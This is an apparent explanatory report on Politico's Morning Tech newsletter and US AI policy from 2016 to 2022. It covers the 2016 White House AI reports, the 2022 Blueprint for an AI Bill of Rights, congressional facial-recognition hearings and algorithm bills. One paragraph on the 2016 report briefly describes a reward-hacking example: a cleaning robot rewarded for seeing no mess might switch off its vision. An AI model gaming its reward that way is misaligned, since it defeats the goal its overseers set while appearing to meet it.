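# Politico Pro's Morning Tech newsletter and US artificial intelligence policy, 2016 to 2022

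## What Morning Tech was and what can be known of its AI coverage

Morning Tech is a technology policy newsletter that Politico, a Washington news organization, sends out each weekday morning. It started in 2010 or earlier and was still running in October 2025, when *Politico taps Long for tech team and Morning Tech newsletter* (Roush, 2025) reported that a new writer was joining. Its readers include congressional staff, regulators, lobbyists and others who work in or around technology policy.

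Between 2016 and 2022, those readers had a new subject to follow in AI policy. The White House published reports on artificial intelligence in 2016. Members of Congress later introduced bills on facial recognition and on algorithms that make decisions about people, a national security commission gave advice, and Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. In October 2022 the White House issued its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Until OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month, AI policy was a slow, technical subject of the kind trade newsletters cover. Soon afterward, it was no longer only a specialist concern.

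### The tip sheet

Morning Tech was a tip sheet, Washington's term for a newsletter of short items for insiders about what is going to happen and who is involved. Silicon Flatirons' *Cristiano Lima*, a biography of one of its former authors, groups it with Politico's "other tip sheets". The best known of these is Playbook, a daily mix of small scoops and analysis that, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, most of Washington reads over its morning coffee. The Hotline, a digest of campaign news, was a forerunner of these newsletters. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, describes it as in effect the first "aggregator", from a time when the main alternative was a clipping service.

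Politico's newsletters vary little in format. Adweek's *The First Newsletter From Newly De-Paywalled Politico Media Is Out Today* describes Morning Media, a sister publication, as paragraphs of uneven length that mix quotations from articles, information and occasional comment, a format it says Playbook readers would find familiar. Many items are about people. Playbook prints a list of birthdays every morning, which The American Mind takes as a sign of how small the audience is.

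Rachel Van Dongen, a former Politico editor who later ran competing newsletters at the Washington Post, says in Digiday's *The Washington Post expands PowerPost, its newsletters for DC power players' inboxes* that influential people in the capital use these newsletters to work out what they need to know for the day. Advertisers want to reach the same readers. Rational 360's *Public Affairs Spending on Email Newsletter Sponsorships* (2019) tracked the groups that sponsored Politico and Axios newsletters, including technology newsletters, in the first half of that year. The sponsorships ran for a week at a time and fell outside the disclosure rules for direct lobbying. A company with business before Congress could therefore advertise to the staff who would handle that business without including the spending in its lobbying reports.

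### Morning Tech and Politico Pro

Politico Pro is Politico's paid subscription service for policy professionals. Morning Tech is older than Pro. In the November 2010 press release announcing Pro, which Poynter (2010) carried as *POLITICO TO LAUNCH 'POLITICO PRO'*, Politico introduced Tony Romm, one of its new technology reporters, as co-author of Morning Tech. Pro opened in February 2011, covering energy, health care and technology, while the main Politico site stayed free.

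The service sold detail and speed. Jim VandeHei, then Politico's executive editor, told Meares, of the Columbia Journalism Review, that play-by-play coverage would be behind the paywall because it would interest mainly people who worked on an issue, lobbied on it or studied it. Pro's editor, Tim Grieve, told reporters to leave out the background paragraphs of a normal news story because subscribers already knew the background. He explained in Nieman Lab's *Politico Pro, one year in* (2012) that a story with 300 words of new information could be 300 words long. Pro also sent alerts of a couple of lines before a reporter had written anything longer. Martin Kady, a later Pro editor, says in the trade case study *How Politico Profited From an "Information Gap"* that members of Congress had read such alerts aloud during a hearing while the reporter was still in the room.

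At launch, Politico Pro charged $2,495 a year for the first subscriber in an organization to follow one subject, by Meares's account. A year later an individual subscription cost $3,295, and group subscriptions started at about $8,000 for five people. Nieman Lab found that organizations held well over 95 percent of subscriptions. By 2015 accounts ran from $10,000 to $300,000 a year and about 93 percent of customers renewed, according to Ingram (2015), in *Politico Pro is a lesson in the benefits of a laser-focused paywall*. Subscriber counts in the press should be compared with care because some count institutions and others count people. The 1,800 subscribers of 2015 were institutions. By the same measure, Pro had 4,500 subscribing organizations in 2019, with 25,000 individual users, according to Business Insider's *As new tech startups muscle into the pricey DC subscription market*. Pro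 by then brought in more than half of Politico's revenue.

Politico Pro's business director told Nieman Lab in 2012 that about a third of Pro's early subscribers worked in government, from congressional offices to state and local agencies, and roughly another third in trade associations and think tanks. Those figures describe Pro as a whole, and nobody outside Politico seems to have published a breakdown for Morning Tech.

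It is also unclear how much of Morning Tech a reader could get without paying. Adweek's *Politico's 'Morning Energy' Shifts Into Raw Masculine Muscle* reported that a sister newsletter, Morning Energy, became part of Pro at the launch in 2011, and in 2015 Press Gazette listed early-morning newsletters as part of a Pro subscription. Politico's staffing memos place Morning Tech in the Pro technology team. But Morning Media, which was open to everyone, replaced a subscriber-only newsletter, so Politico could change whether a newsletter required a subscription. No independent account explains the terms on which non-subscribers received Morning Tech between 2016 and 2022.

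Critics of this kind of journalism have worried less about its price than about its effect on the reporting. In *Confessions of a paywall journalist*, a 2015 essay for Washington Monthly, John Heltman recalls covering a federal permit for offshore drilling in 2009 for a newsletter on water policy. An environmentalist told him that government oversight of drilling was hopelessly inadequate. Heltman wrote about the permit, because that was what law firms and companies paid thousands of dollars to read, and did not pursue the larger story about oversight. Five months later the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded. A 2025 essay in Talking Points Memo similarly argues that coverage for lobbyists and investors dwells on whether a bill will pass and who is influencing it, and tends to neglect the stakes outside Washington. Both essays discuss this branch of journalism in general and neither examines Morning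 Tech, so they cannot settle whether its AI items had this fault.

### The writers

For most of the period, one reporter at a time ran the newsletter. Most of this chronology comes from the trade site Talking Biz News. In May 2018, *Politico taps Lima to write tech newsletter* (Roush, 2018) reprinted the memo that gave the job to Cristiano Lima, until then a breaking-news reporter. Alexandra Levine, who had run the *New York Today* newsletter at the New York Times, took over in March 2019 (Roush, 2019, *Politico hires Levine to write the Morning Tech newsletter*). She moved to privacy reporting at some point after February 2021 and left for Forbes early in 2022 (Ahmed, 2022, *Levine departs Politico for Forbes*). Mallory Culhane, who had already contributed to the newsletter, became its main writer in February 2023 (Roush, 2023, *Culhane becomes Politico's Morning Tech writer*).

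That leaves two gaps, one from 2016 to early 2018 and another between Levine and Culhane. The White House published its AI reports during the first gap and its Blueprint during the second, so even the name of Morning Tech's writer is missing for both events.

The best outside account of how an issue came together is a podcast interview with Levine. Duke Today's *Tackling Technology's Unintended Consequences* (2019) notes that Matt Perault, a former director of public policy at Facebook, started the series, "TBD: Technology by Design", at Duke University. The University of North Carolina's Center on Technology Policy later hosted it, and the listing site Chartable dates the Levine episode to February 3, 2021. The center's description says the newsletter reached subscribers at 6 a.m. every weekday and calls Levine the force behind it, who decided each day what to cover and how to present it.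 She also discussed how she set boundaries in what the center calls a 24-hour job. So Levine largely decided whether an AI story ran on a given morning and how high up it appeared.

In an interview for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation, Alexandra S. Levine described her beat as new technologies and the political debates and ethical questions beneath them (Miller, 2020, *Alexandra S. Levine*). Her examples of technology addressing large social problems included the use of AI to strengthen election security. She was describing her aims to a business audience, so the interview is not a record of what she printed.

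The job descriptions for Morning Tech emphasize more established topics than AI. Kady wrote in a 2018 memo that Lima would cover everything from Facebook's privacy crisis to political fights at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). An undated advertisement for the post on Talking Biz News, which calls Morning Tech the centerpiece of Politico's technology policy coverage, lists knowledge of technology or telecom policy as a qualification and does not mention AI. The Washington Post did include AI among the topics of its competing newsletter, The Technology 202, in the launch announcement that Roush (2018) reported in *Washington Post starts a tech newsletter*. This contrast is weak evidence of a difference in coverage, because hiring memos mention whatever is in the news that month and Morning Tech ran AI items regardless.

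### What others recorded of its AI items

The fullest outside record of those items is on the website of TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in Congress. The site lists the group's press mentions, several of which come from Morning Tech. The group's fellowship has run since 2016 and lets computer scientists and engineers spend a year as policy advisers to lawmakers, according to IAPP's *TechCongress taking applications for Congressional Innovation Fellowship*.

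This evidence is thin and skewed. Without the newsletter's archive, any account of its AI coverage has to rest on other people's descriptions and excerpts, and organizations tend to save the items that mention them. TechCongress, for example, had more reason to save a paragraph about its fellows than one about a committee report. The excerpts cannot show how often or how prominently Morning Tech covered AI, or what it left out. No outside description has turned up of its coverage of the 2016 White House reports, the national security commission, the 2020 act or the 2022 Blueprint, though it may have covered them. Pro's ban on forwarding its content, which Nieman Lab reported in 2012, may also have limited what others preserved.

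A Politico story about AI cannot be assumed to have run in Morning Tech, because Politico also published through Pro alerts, longer Pro stories, its free site and other newsletters, and the same reporters wrote for several of them. According to the job advertisement, Morning Tech's writer would also have the chance to file daily and breaking news. Levine was already a privacy reporter when OnePitch (2022) described her as closely following debates over facial recognition.

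The earliest of the TechCongress excerpts shows how easily Politico's newsletters can be confused with one another. In April 2019 TechCongress posted, as a Morning Tech item, a paragraph congratulating its eight new fellows. In the post, *POLITICO – Trouble at the federal CIO's office*, the paragraph opens with "From our friends at Morning Tech". That is an unlikely way for a newsletter to refer to itself, so the excerpt probably comes from another Politico newsletter that had picked up the item.

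The paragraph said that the fellows would advise lawmakers on subjects including national security, election security, AI and facial recognition, and listed their postings. Aaron Barruga went to Senator Tom Cotton, Leisel Bogan to Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Allison Hutchings to Senator Brian Schatz. Eric Mill joined Senator Amy Klobuchar, Maggi Molina joined Senator Mike Rounds, and Emily Paul joined Representative Mark Takano. Frank Reyes went to the Democratic staff of the House Homeland Security Committee and Nate Wilkins to the Republican staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The paragraph did not say which fellow would handle AI. The list was of little use to a general reader, but a lobbyist or agency official with an AI matter to raise could learn from it which eight offices had just gained someone able to follow a technical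 argument, and whom to ask for.

Three of the people on the April list appeared again six months later, in the issue of October 17, 2019, which TechCongress excerpted under the heading *Politico's Morning Tech*. Barruga had become vice president of development at Epirus, a defense systems startup, Hutchings was now a technology policy adviser to Senator Ron Wyden, and Molina had joined the advocacy group Demand Progress as policy manager. The item does not mention AI, but readers who had noted down the April list could use it to update three of the eight entries. Hutchings had stayed in the Senate, while Epirus and Demand Progress had each hired someone who had worked in a senator's office.

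Later excerpts follow the same pattern. The newsletter had a regular "transitions" section for such news, which Sarquis Elias (2020), in *Politico*, mentions in a post about the next class of fellows. Some of these posts also include the issue's title, which hints at its lead story. In January 2020 the lead was a facial recognition hearing. In August 2020, when TechCongress recorded another round of placements under *Politico's Morning Tech*, it was the scale of misinformation on Facebook, and in early 2021 it was Jessica Rosenworcel's first public meeting as head of the FCC. A few titles out of several hundred issues are weak evidence of how much of the newsletter's coverage concerned AI, but they do place an AI subject at the top of the newsletter nearly three years before ChatGPT.

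Only one of the excerpts deals with AI policy itself. In March 2022, Morning Tech quoted Alice Hau, a fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee, on whether a privacy law should restrict AI researchers' access to personal data. TechCongress posted the item as *Politico: Could Congress fix AI bias with privacy rules?* Insiders learned from it that the senators were undecided and that someone working at the committee was willing to say so on the record.

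## Two White House documents: the 2016 AI reports and the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

President Obama's White House discussed bias in AI in a report in October 2016, more than five years before Morning Tech's March 2022 item on the subject. President Biden's White House made protection against it one of the five principles of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led the work on both documents. Congress set up the office in 1976 to advise the president. According to OSTP's *About this Document*, it also coordinates science policy across agencies and helps review their research budgets. It does not regulate companies.

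With no outside description to go on, how Morning Tech covered either document remains unknown.

### How the Obama White House produced its reports

In May 2016 the White House announced four public workshops on AI and a new interagency group to follow the technology (Inside Privacy, 2016). The workshops covered law and governance in Seattle, social good in Washington, safety and control in Pittsburgh, and social and economic effects in New York. OSTP co-hosted these and a fifth, added later, in Palo Alto during an entrepreneurship summit. More than 2,000 people attended the five workshops in person. OSTP also asked for written comments in June, received 161 and published them in September.

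The interagency group then wrote the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The executive branch coordinates its science policy through the council. The report came out in October with a separate strategic plan for federally funded AI research. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that had campaigned for years for openness about algorithms, announced both in *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence*. It quoted a line from the council's report about keeping AI systems governable and understandable.

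### What the October report recommended

The report contains 23 recommendations, most of them for federal agencies, and none proposes a general law on AI. Most people who commented had advised against broad regulation of AI research or practice, and the National Science and Technology Council took a similar position. It said that when AI was added to a product the government already regulated, such as a car or an aircraft, officials should first check whether existing rules covered the new risk, and adapt them if they did not. Agencies would need senior staff with technical knowledge to make that judgment.

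Self-driving cars were the main case study. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million vehicle miles, so a machine has to handle many rare situations correctly to match them. A system that learns from data is most reliable in situations that resemble its training examples, and carmakers had no common way to report near misses that could supply examples of rare situations. The council therefore recommended that the Department of Transportation work with industry and researchers to share more data.

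The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. The council wanted basic and long-term projects to get priority, because a company that pays for basic research bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone. It also called for ethics teaching in computer science courses, closer monitoring of AI in other countries, a single government policy on autonomous weapons, and a study of the AI workforce and its diversity.

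Two recommendations dealt with decisions about individuals. The first was that federal agencies that use AI for such decisions should verify that the systems work and are fair. The second was that agencies that give grants to states and cities should review the grant terms to ensure that AI products bought with the money are transparent and supported by evidence.

The council also explained how a system could discriminate without anyone intending it to. Its example, from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, is a model that detects false names on an online service. Invented names tend to be unusual, so the model learns to treat any first name that occurs only once in its data as likely false. That rule works well for most people, but the first names of a small ethnic group will also be rare in the data because the group is small. The model will therefore wrongly flag members of that group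 more often.

### Safety and very general AI

AI experts at the workshops said that concerns about safety and control were among the main obstacles to using AI. A system that behaves well in a laboratory will encounter objects and events in the outside world that its designers never considered. To illustrate this, the council used the example of a cleaning robot from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. If its designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it may switch off its vision. If it learns by trying things out, it may put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. The council recommended that AI and safety specialists build a field of AI safety engineering, drawing on experience with aircraft, power plants and bridges.

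It was much less concerned about general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. The council agreed with what it took to be the private-sector consensus that such a system was at least decades away. Expert opinion was more divided. The report's notes give predictions ranging from 2030 to centuries ahead, and in a survey the report cites, half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040.

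The council concluded that fears about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy. It argued that the government should deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and fund research on longer-term ones, and that this near-term policy should be almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. The argument holds only as long as preparing for general AI requires nothing beyond what existing problems require, and it gets weaker the sooner such systems arrive. The council hedged by telling its subcommittee to watch for milestones, such as a robot that could do all routine housework as well as a person, and by asking companies to tell the government when one was near.

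The October report left jobs to a follow-up, which the White House published in December. *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* predicted that AI would raise productivity, change the skills employers want, affect some regions and wage levels more than others, create some jobs while ending others, and put some people out of work at least for a time. It named drivers and cashiers as likely to be affected, but said the available evidence made specific predictions impossible. The effects might be no larger than the workforce trends of recent decades, or they might be a much bigger shock. The White House proposed to invest in AI, train people for new jobs and help workers through the change.

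### Where the Blueprint came from

The Blueprint began as an October 2021 opinion article in Wired, *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World*, by Eric Lander, then the director of OSTP, and Alondra Nelson, one of its deputy directors. They argued that Americans needed protection from powerful technologies, much as the original Bill of Rights had protected them from a powerful government. The possible rights they listed included knowing when AI influences a decision about one's civil rights and having a remedy when an algorithm does harm. They suggested that the government could enforce such rights by refusing to buy products that failed to respect them, requiring its contractors to respect them, or adopting new laws and regulations.

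The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) spent the next year on panel discussions, listening sessions and a formal request for information about biometrics, and released the resulting *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* on October 4, 2022. The *Blueprint* covers any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. It consists of five principles and a much longer technical companion with practical steps for each principle.

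| Principle | What OSTP asks of a system's designer |
|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | Consult the people the system will affect, test it in realistic conditions, compare it with the existing process, monitor it, and be prepared not to use it |
| Algorithmic discrimination protections | Look for unfair effects on protected groups in the data and the design, and test for them before and after launch |
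| Data privacy | Collect only what the task strictly needs, ask for consent to a specific use, and let people see and correct their data |
| Notice and explanation | Tell people that a system is in use, who is responsible for it and how it contributed to the outcome |
| Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback | Let people opt out where appropriate, and give them quick access to a person who can fix a mistake |

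### The discrimination principle applied to a hiring tool

OSTP's Blueprint gives several examples of algorithmic discrimination, including a hiring tool that learned the features of a company's employees, most of whom were men. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

The work starts with the hiring records and the history behind them. If the company has mostly hired men, a model built to select people similar to past hires will tend to favor men. The employer wants people who can do the job well, and similarity to past hires is a poor way to identify them.

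OSTP next addresses proxies, attributes that correlate closely with a protected characteristic. Deleting the applicant's sex from the data does not solve the problem, because a word such as "women's" carries the same information. OSTP asks developers to test their data for proxies and to remove or replace any they find, or at least make sure that they do not have undue weight.

The developer then compares results between groups. Suppose that 600 men and 400 women apply, and the tool puts forward 120 of the men (20 percent) and 40 of the women (10 percent). OSTP also wants the developer to check calibration, or whether a given score means the same thing for a woman as for a man. The developer should store the demographic data for these tests separately from the data the tool uses.

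The developer should respond to a gap like this one by trying other models and choosing the one that least harms the disadvantaged group, or by changing the inputs. If the gap remains too large, the employer should reconsider using the tool at all. An employer that keeps it should document and justify the disparity, and should continue testing once real applicants are using the tool. Outside evaluators should have access. The results go into an algorithmic impact assessment, which reports the system's effects and what its operators did about them. OSTP wants these assessments made public whenever possible.

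The Blueprint does not settle how large a gap is acceptable or what counts as a good justification. OSTP expected others to write more detailed standards for particular sectors.

### Why it bound nobody

The Blueprint is a white paper. According to its disclaimer, it is not binding and is not U.S. government policy. It changes no statute or regulation and creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. An employer could therefore ignore its recommendations without breaking any new rule, although a biased hiring tool might still violate existing civil rights law. The Blueprint also does not restrict lawful police, intelligence or national security work. OSTP acknowledged that some of the protections would need new laws. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill then before Congress, would have required some companies to conduct impact assessments.

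### Criticism and replies

Readers noticed the Blueprint's lack of force at once. The HR Policy Association, which represents human resources executives, described the White House as treading "(very) lightly" in *White House Issues Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) and pointed out that a "blueprint" for a bill of rights was a step back from the bill of rights the White House had originally called for. The South China Morning Post's *US unveils artificial intelligence 'Bill of Rights' to safeguard civil rights* also noted at the top that the document lacked specific enforcement actions. The record from 2021 supports the criticism, since Lander and Nelson had themselves raised the possibility of using federal purchasing and new laws.

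OSTP answered that the document would lead to other things. Its staff offered it to project managers as a checklist and to policymakers as text they could write into law. *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, 2022) calls the agency measures announced the same day "only a down payment". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2022) lists those measures, which included stronger Labor Department enforcement of the rules on reporting workplace surveillance, and guidance on how disability law applies to hiring algorithms. The guidance explained duties that employers already had. The administration also promised new policies on government purchases of AI, which The Nexus of Privacy's *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"* singled out as potentially having a big impact. The Nexus of Privacy found the Blueprint stronger than expected and saw policy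 changes as the next step.

The case that the Blueprint went too far rests on its breadth. The law firm Perkins Coie noted, without objecting, in *White House Adopts Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* that the document is not limited to artificial intelligence. OSTP's definition includes any process that uses computation to make or aid decisions, so a small firm that ranks job applicants with a spreadsheet formula could fall within it. Consultation, testing, monitoring and public reporting would be a lot to ask of that firm. OSTP answered in the text that simple tools can do the same harm as sophisticated ones, and that the safeguards should be in proportion to the harm at stake. Neither answer specifies how much testing would be enough for the small firm, but the firm could decide that for itself while the Blueprint was voluntary.

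### The two documents compared

The 2016 reports were meant to prepare the government and the economy for a technology the administration wanted to encourage. They cover research budgets, drones, weapons, jobs and general AI, with a few pages on discrimination. The Blueprint is about protecting people from automated systems, whether or not those systems use AI, and addresses the person affected as "you". Both documents use hiring as an example. In 2016 the council warned in one paragraph that a model trained on biased decisions could repeat them, while in 2022 OSTP set out how to test for the problem and what to do about it.

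Neither the 2016 reports nor the Blueprint created any legal duty, but the 2016 recommendations were mainly for agencies that answer to the president. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 later gave a legal basis to federal coordination of AI research, one of the reports' themes. The Blueprint was far more detailed about what companies should do, but OSTP had no authority over them.

### What became of the Blueprint

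President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023 that set standards in areas including equity and civil rights, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden-Era AI Executive Order*. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). The Conference Board, a business research group, concluded in *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* that the Blueprint was probably "no longer operative" either. The Blueprint had never been legally binding, and it no longer had the administration's support. The White House also removed the Blueprint from its website immediately, according to *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI*, a post on a website about state AI legislation. The National Archives keeps a copy in its archive of the Biden White House website.

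The same post credits the Blueprint with a profound influence on state and local rules. But the Blueprint could not have influenced the best-known local law on hiring tools, which New York City adopted in 2021, a year before the Blueprint came out. In September 2026, the New York City Public Advocate, an elected watchdog, wrote in *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) that states and cities were still finding their own way because the country had no comprehensive AI law. A month earlier, civil rights advocates quoted in Brown's *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front* (2026) warned that new federal policies could make it harder for states to regulate AI systems that discriminate.

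## Facial recognition and algorithm bills in Congress

Unlike the Blueprint, an act of Congress could bind companies and police departments. By October 2022, members had spent more than three years on proposals to limit the government's use of facial recognition and to make large companies check the software they use for decisions about people, but Congress passed none of them.

Politico's reporting on facial recognition is better documented than the rest of its AI coverage from these years. The outlets that summarized it credit Politico but do not mention Morning Tech, so it is unclear how much of this reporting appeared in the newsletter.

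### The 2019 hearings

The House Oversight Committee held its first hearing of the year on facial recognition on May 22, 2019. The committee's transcript, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), shows the two parties reaching the same conclusion for different reasons. The chairman, Elijah Cummings, a Maryland Democrat, had walked through Baltimore with protesters after Freddie Gray died at the hands of the police in 2015. He later learned that the police had used facial recognition to find and arrest people at the protests, and thought they had probably scanned him too. The senior Republican, Jim Jordan of Ohio, was more troubled that the FBI could search driver's license photos from some 18 states when no state legislature had voted on it. Jordan called for a "time out". MeriTalk reported that his colleague Mark Meadows told the witnesses they had hit the "sweet spot" where progressives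 and conservatives meet.

Three of the five witnesses asked for a moratorium on police use of facial recognition until rules were in place, but they disagreed on what should end it. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, wanted to wait for scientific evidence that the technology was mature. Neema Singh Guliani of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wanted to wait until legislators had debated which uses to allow, if any.

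Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, proposed that Congress set permanent rules. These would ban scanning crowds without suspicion of a particular person, but would let police search for a specific suspect if they swore that they had probable cause and took care not to collect other people's faces. Cedric Alexander, a 40-year police veteran, agreed that police were using the technology without any federal law or even accepted good practice. But he doubted that a total moratorium was the answer while the country still faced threats, and asked for training and standards.

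Clare Garvie of Georgetown University described police running face searches on unsuitable images, a problem that better software would not fix. New York police looking for a beer thief had submitted a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson. Other officers had submitted drawings, or had pasted one person's eyes or mouth into another's picture. Defendants often never learned that a face search had led to them, so they could not challenge it. Guliani said that, by contrast, a defense lawyer can ask an eyewitness how far away he was standing.

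A second hearing, on June 4, dealt with federal agencies. An official of the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, testified that the FBI had not adequately answered five of the office's recommendations, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Oversight Committee Held Bipartisan Hearing on Federal Agencies’ Use of Facial Recognition* (2019). MeriTalk found a more positive mood at a House Homeland Security Committee hearing in July.

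### The evidence on error rates

The facial recognition test that lawmakers mentioned most often was one the ACLU ran on members of Congress in July 2018. The ACLU loaded 25,000 arrest photos into Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service, and searched them for every member. Snow (2018) reported in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* that the software wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members to people in the arrest photos. The test cost $12.33. People of color made up about 20 percent of Congress but nearly 40 percent of the false matches. The software misidentified roughly one in ten members of color and one in 25 of the others, though 28 errors are too few for a precise ratio. Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat and one of the 28, later said he had not been paying attention to the issue before the test.

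Amazon objected to the ACLU's use of Rekognition's default match threshold of 80 percent. Rekognition gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold the user chooses. An Amazon spokesperson said the company advised police to use at least 95 percent, and Matt Wood, an Amazon manager, then wrote that they should use 99 percent, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). Wood said Amazon had repeated the test against a collection of faces 30 times larger and found no misidentifications.

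The threshold does make a large difference, so the ACLU's 5 percent error rate doesn't show what error rate a careful police department would get. But no federal law required departments to be careful, and the software's default threshold was 80 percent. A higher threshold also makes the software miss more of the people it should find.

Buolamwini's studies tested how well commercial software guessed the gender of a face. Software from IBM, Microsoft and Amazon was wrong no more than 1 percent of the time for lighter-skinned men, but in the worst case more than 30 percent of the time for darker-skinned women. Wood (2019) replied in *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition* that software that describes a face is a different tool from software that matches two faces.

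Government scientists agreed with him on that point, and found large disparities in face matching as well. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports a test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. NIST ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. It counted false positives, in which an algorithm matches photos of two different people, and false negatives, in which it fails to match two photos of the same person.

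False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With a hundredfold gap, an algorithm that mistakes one pair of strangers in 100,000 for the same person in one group will do so for one pair in 1,000 in another. In the application photos, the rates were highest for people from East and West Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the faces used to train an algorithm affect its error rates. In the American mugshots, the rates were highest for American Indians and higher than average for Black and Asian people. Women had more false positives than men. False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three.

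The averages hid wide differences between products. Some highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives, so a police department's choice of supplier could matter a great deal. The test did not include Amazon, which sold to the police. The company said its cloud-based software did not work with NIST's procedures, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Federal study finds race, gender affect face-scanning tech*.

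Grother and colleagues also pointed out that many investigators set no threshold. The software always returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, for example 50, and a person picks from them. The outcome then depends on human judgment, which the test did not measure. The Los Angeles Times (2019) expected the findings to do little to settle the debate between critics and defenders of the technology, and either side could quote them.

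### What Politico reported

In August 2019 Politico reported that the Oversight Committee was considering a bill to freeze funding for any new or expanded use of facial recognition by federal agencies. Biometric Update's *U.S. House Committee in talks to restrict federal funding for facial biometrics* gives the fullest outside account. Jordan told Politico that he wanted no money spent on expanding existing systems or buying new ones, and that restrictions on existing uses were also under discussion. He hoped for quick progress in September. Cummings said the committee had not called for a broad moratorium, though he personally thought it should consider one. He had earlier promised both a moratorium and a bill in Roll Call's *Bipartisan thumbs down to facial recognition technology*.

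The advocacy group EPIC presented the news to its supporters as a plan by House leaders in *Congress to Consider Moratorium on Facial Recognition* (2019). That made it sound further along than it was, since by Jordan's account the talks were mainly between staff members and nobody had settled the text. The report was useful to lobbyists because they still had time to influence the bill. Police groups tried to do so, and on October 21 the National Association of Police Organizations (NAPO, 2019) wrote to the committee in "strong opposition" to any moratorium, ban or undue limit on police use.

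By then Carolyn Maloney of New York was the committee's acting chair, because Cummings had died. In December Politico's Janosch Delcker and Cristiano Lima, who had written Morning Tech until that spring, reported that the effort had stalled. MacDailyNews' *The fight against facial recognition hits impasse across the West* (2019) reprinted extracts from their report. Delcker and Lima blamed "unrelated reasons" in the House, including Cummings's death and bitterness over the impeachment of President Trump, and said that narrower Senate proposals were slow to win support. They also blamed Western governments' desire to use the technology themselves. The police letter supports that explanation, and this desire was more likely to last than the problems in the House.

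### From a joint effort to Democratic bills

The committee held a third hearing on January 15, 2020, probably the one that Morning Tech covered at the top of an issue that month. Maloney promised to introduce a bill "in the very near future", according to the House Oversight Committee's *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)* (2020). Jordan also had a bill in mind, but his was now about transparency and would first require agencies to disclose what technology they had and how they used it. He also said he did not want to hold back private companies, whose products were the subject of the hearing.

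Meadows warned his colleagues against relying on the error rates. He predicted that the false positives would be gone within months, leaving anyone who had argued only from accuracy without an argument. He was less worried about software misidentifying Gomez than about the government misusing a correct identification. His point about privacy did not depend on his timetable, which was very optimistic given NIST's results a month earlier.

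By July 2020 the pressure to restrict facial recognition was coming only from Democrats. A group of them in the House asked their leaders to prohibit spending on the technology in the next year's budget, after reports that federal agencies had used biometric surveillance on peaceful protesters, according to Biometric Update's *Letter to Pelosi*. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act in 2020 and again in 2021. It would have barred federal agencies from using the technology until Congress passed a law to allow it. In September 2022 Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed a bill to let police use it with a warrant, an approach closer to Ferguson's. None of these bills passed.

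### The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019

Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke, all Democrats, introduced a much broader bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, in April 2019. It covered automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or helps make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job. Companies would have to do an impact assessment of each high-risk system, new or existing.

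The bill that Wyden (2019) introduced in the Senate would require a company to study a system and its training data for accuracy, fairness, bias, discrimination, privacy and security. The company would also have to check how well the system protected personal information, and correct any problems it found. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, would write the detailed rules. Breaking them would count as an unfair or deceptive practice, which the FTC already had the power to pursue.

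The bill applied to companies with more than $50 million in annual revenue or with data on more than a million consumers or their devices. For example, a company with $30 million in annual revenue that scored rental applicants for landlords would have been covered if it had files on 1.2 million renters, but not if it had files on 900,000. If covered, the company would have had to assess its scoring system, which would have counted as high-risk because the scores affected whether people got a home and drew on sensitive personal details such as job histories.

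### Objections and the 2022 version

*How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act* (New, 2019) made five complaints, one of them about that exemption. Joshua New wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank rather than an industry association, but several of his points concerned the burden on business. His main argument was that if a decision can seriously harm someone, the law should treat it the same way whether a person or a program makes it. He argued that singling out programs would discourage companies from using AI. The obvious reply is that civil rights law already covers human decisions, and that one flawed program can repeat the same mistake for every applicant at every company that buys it.

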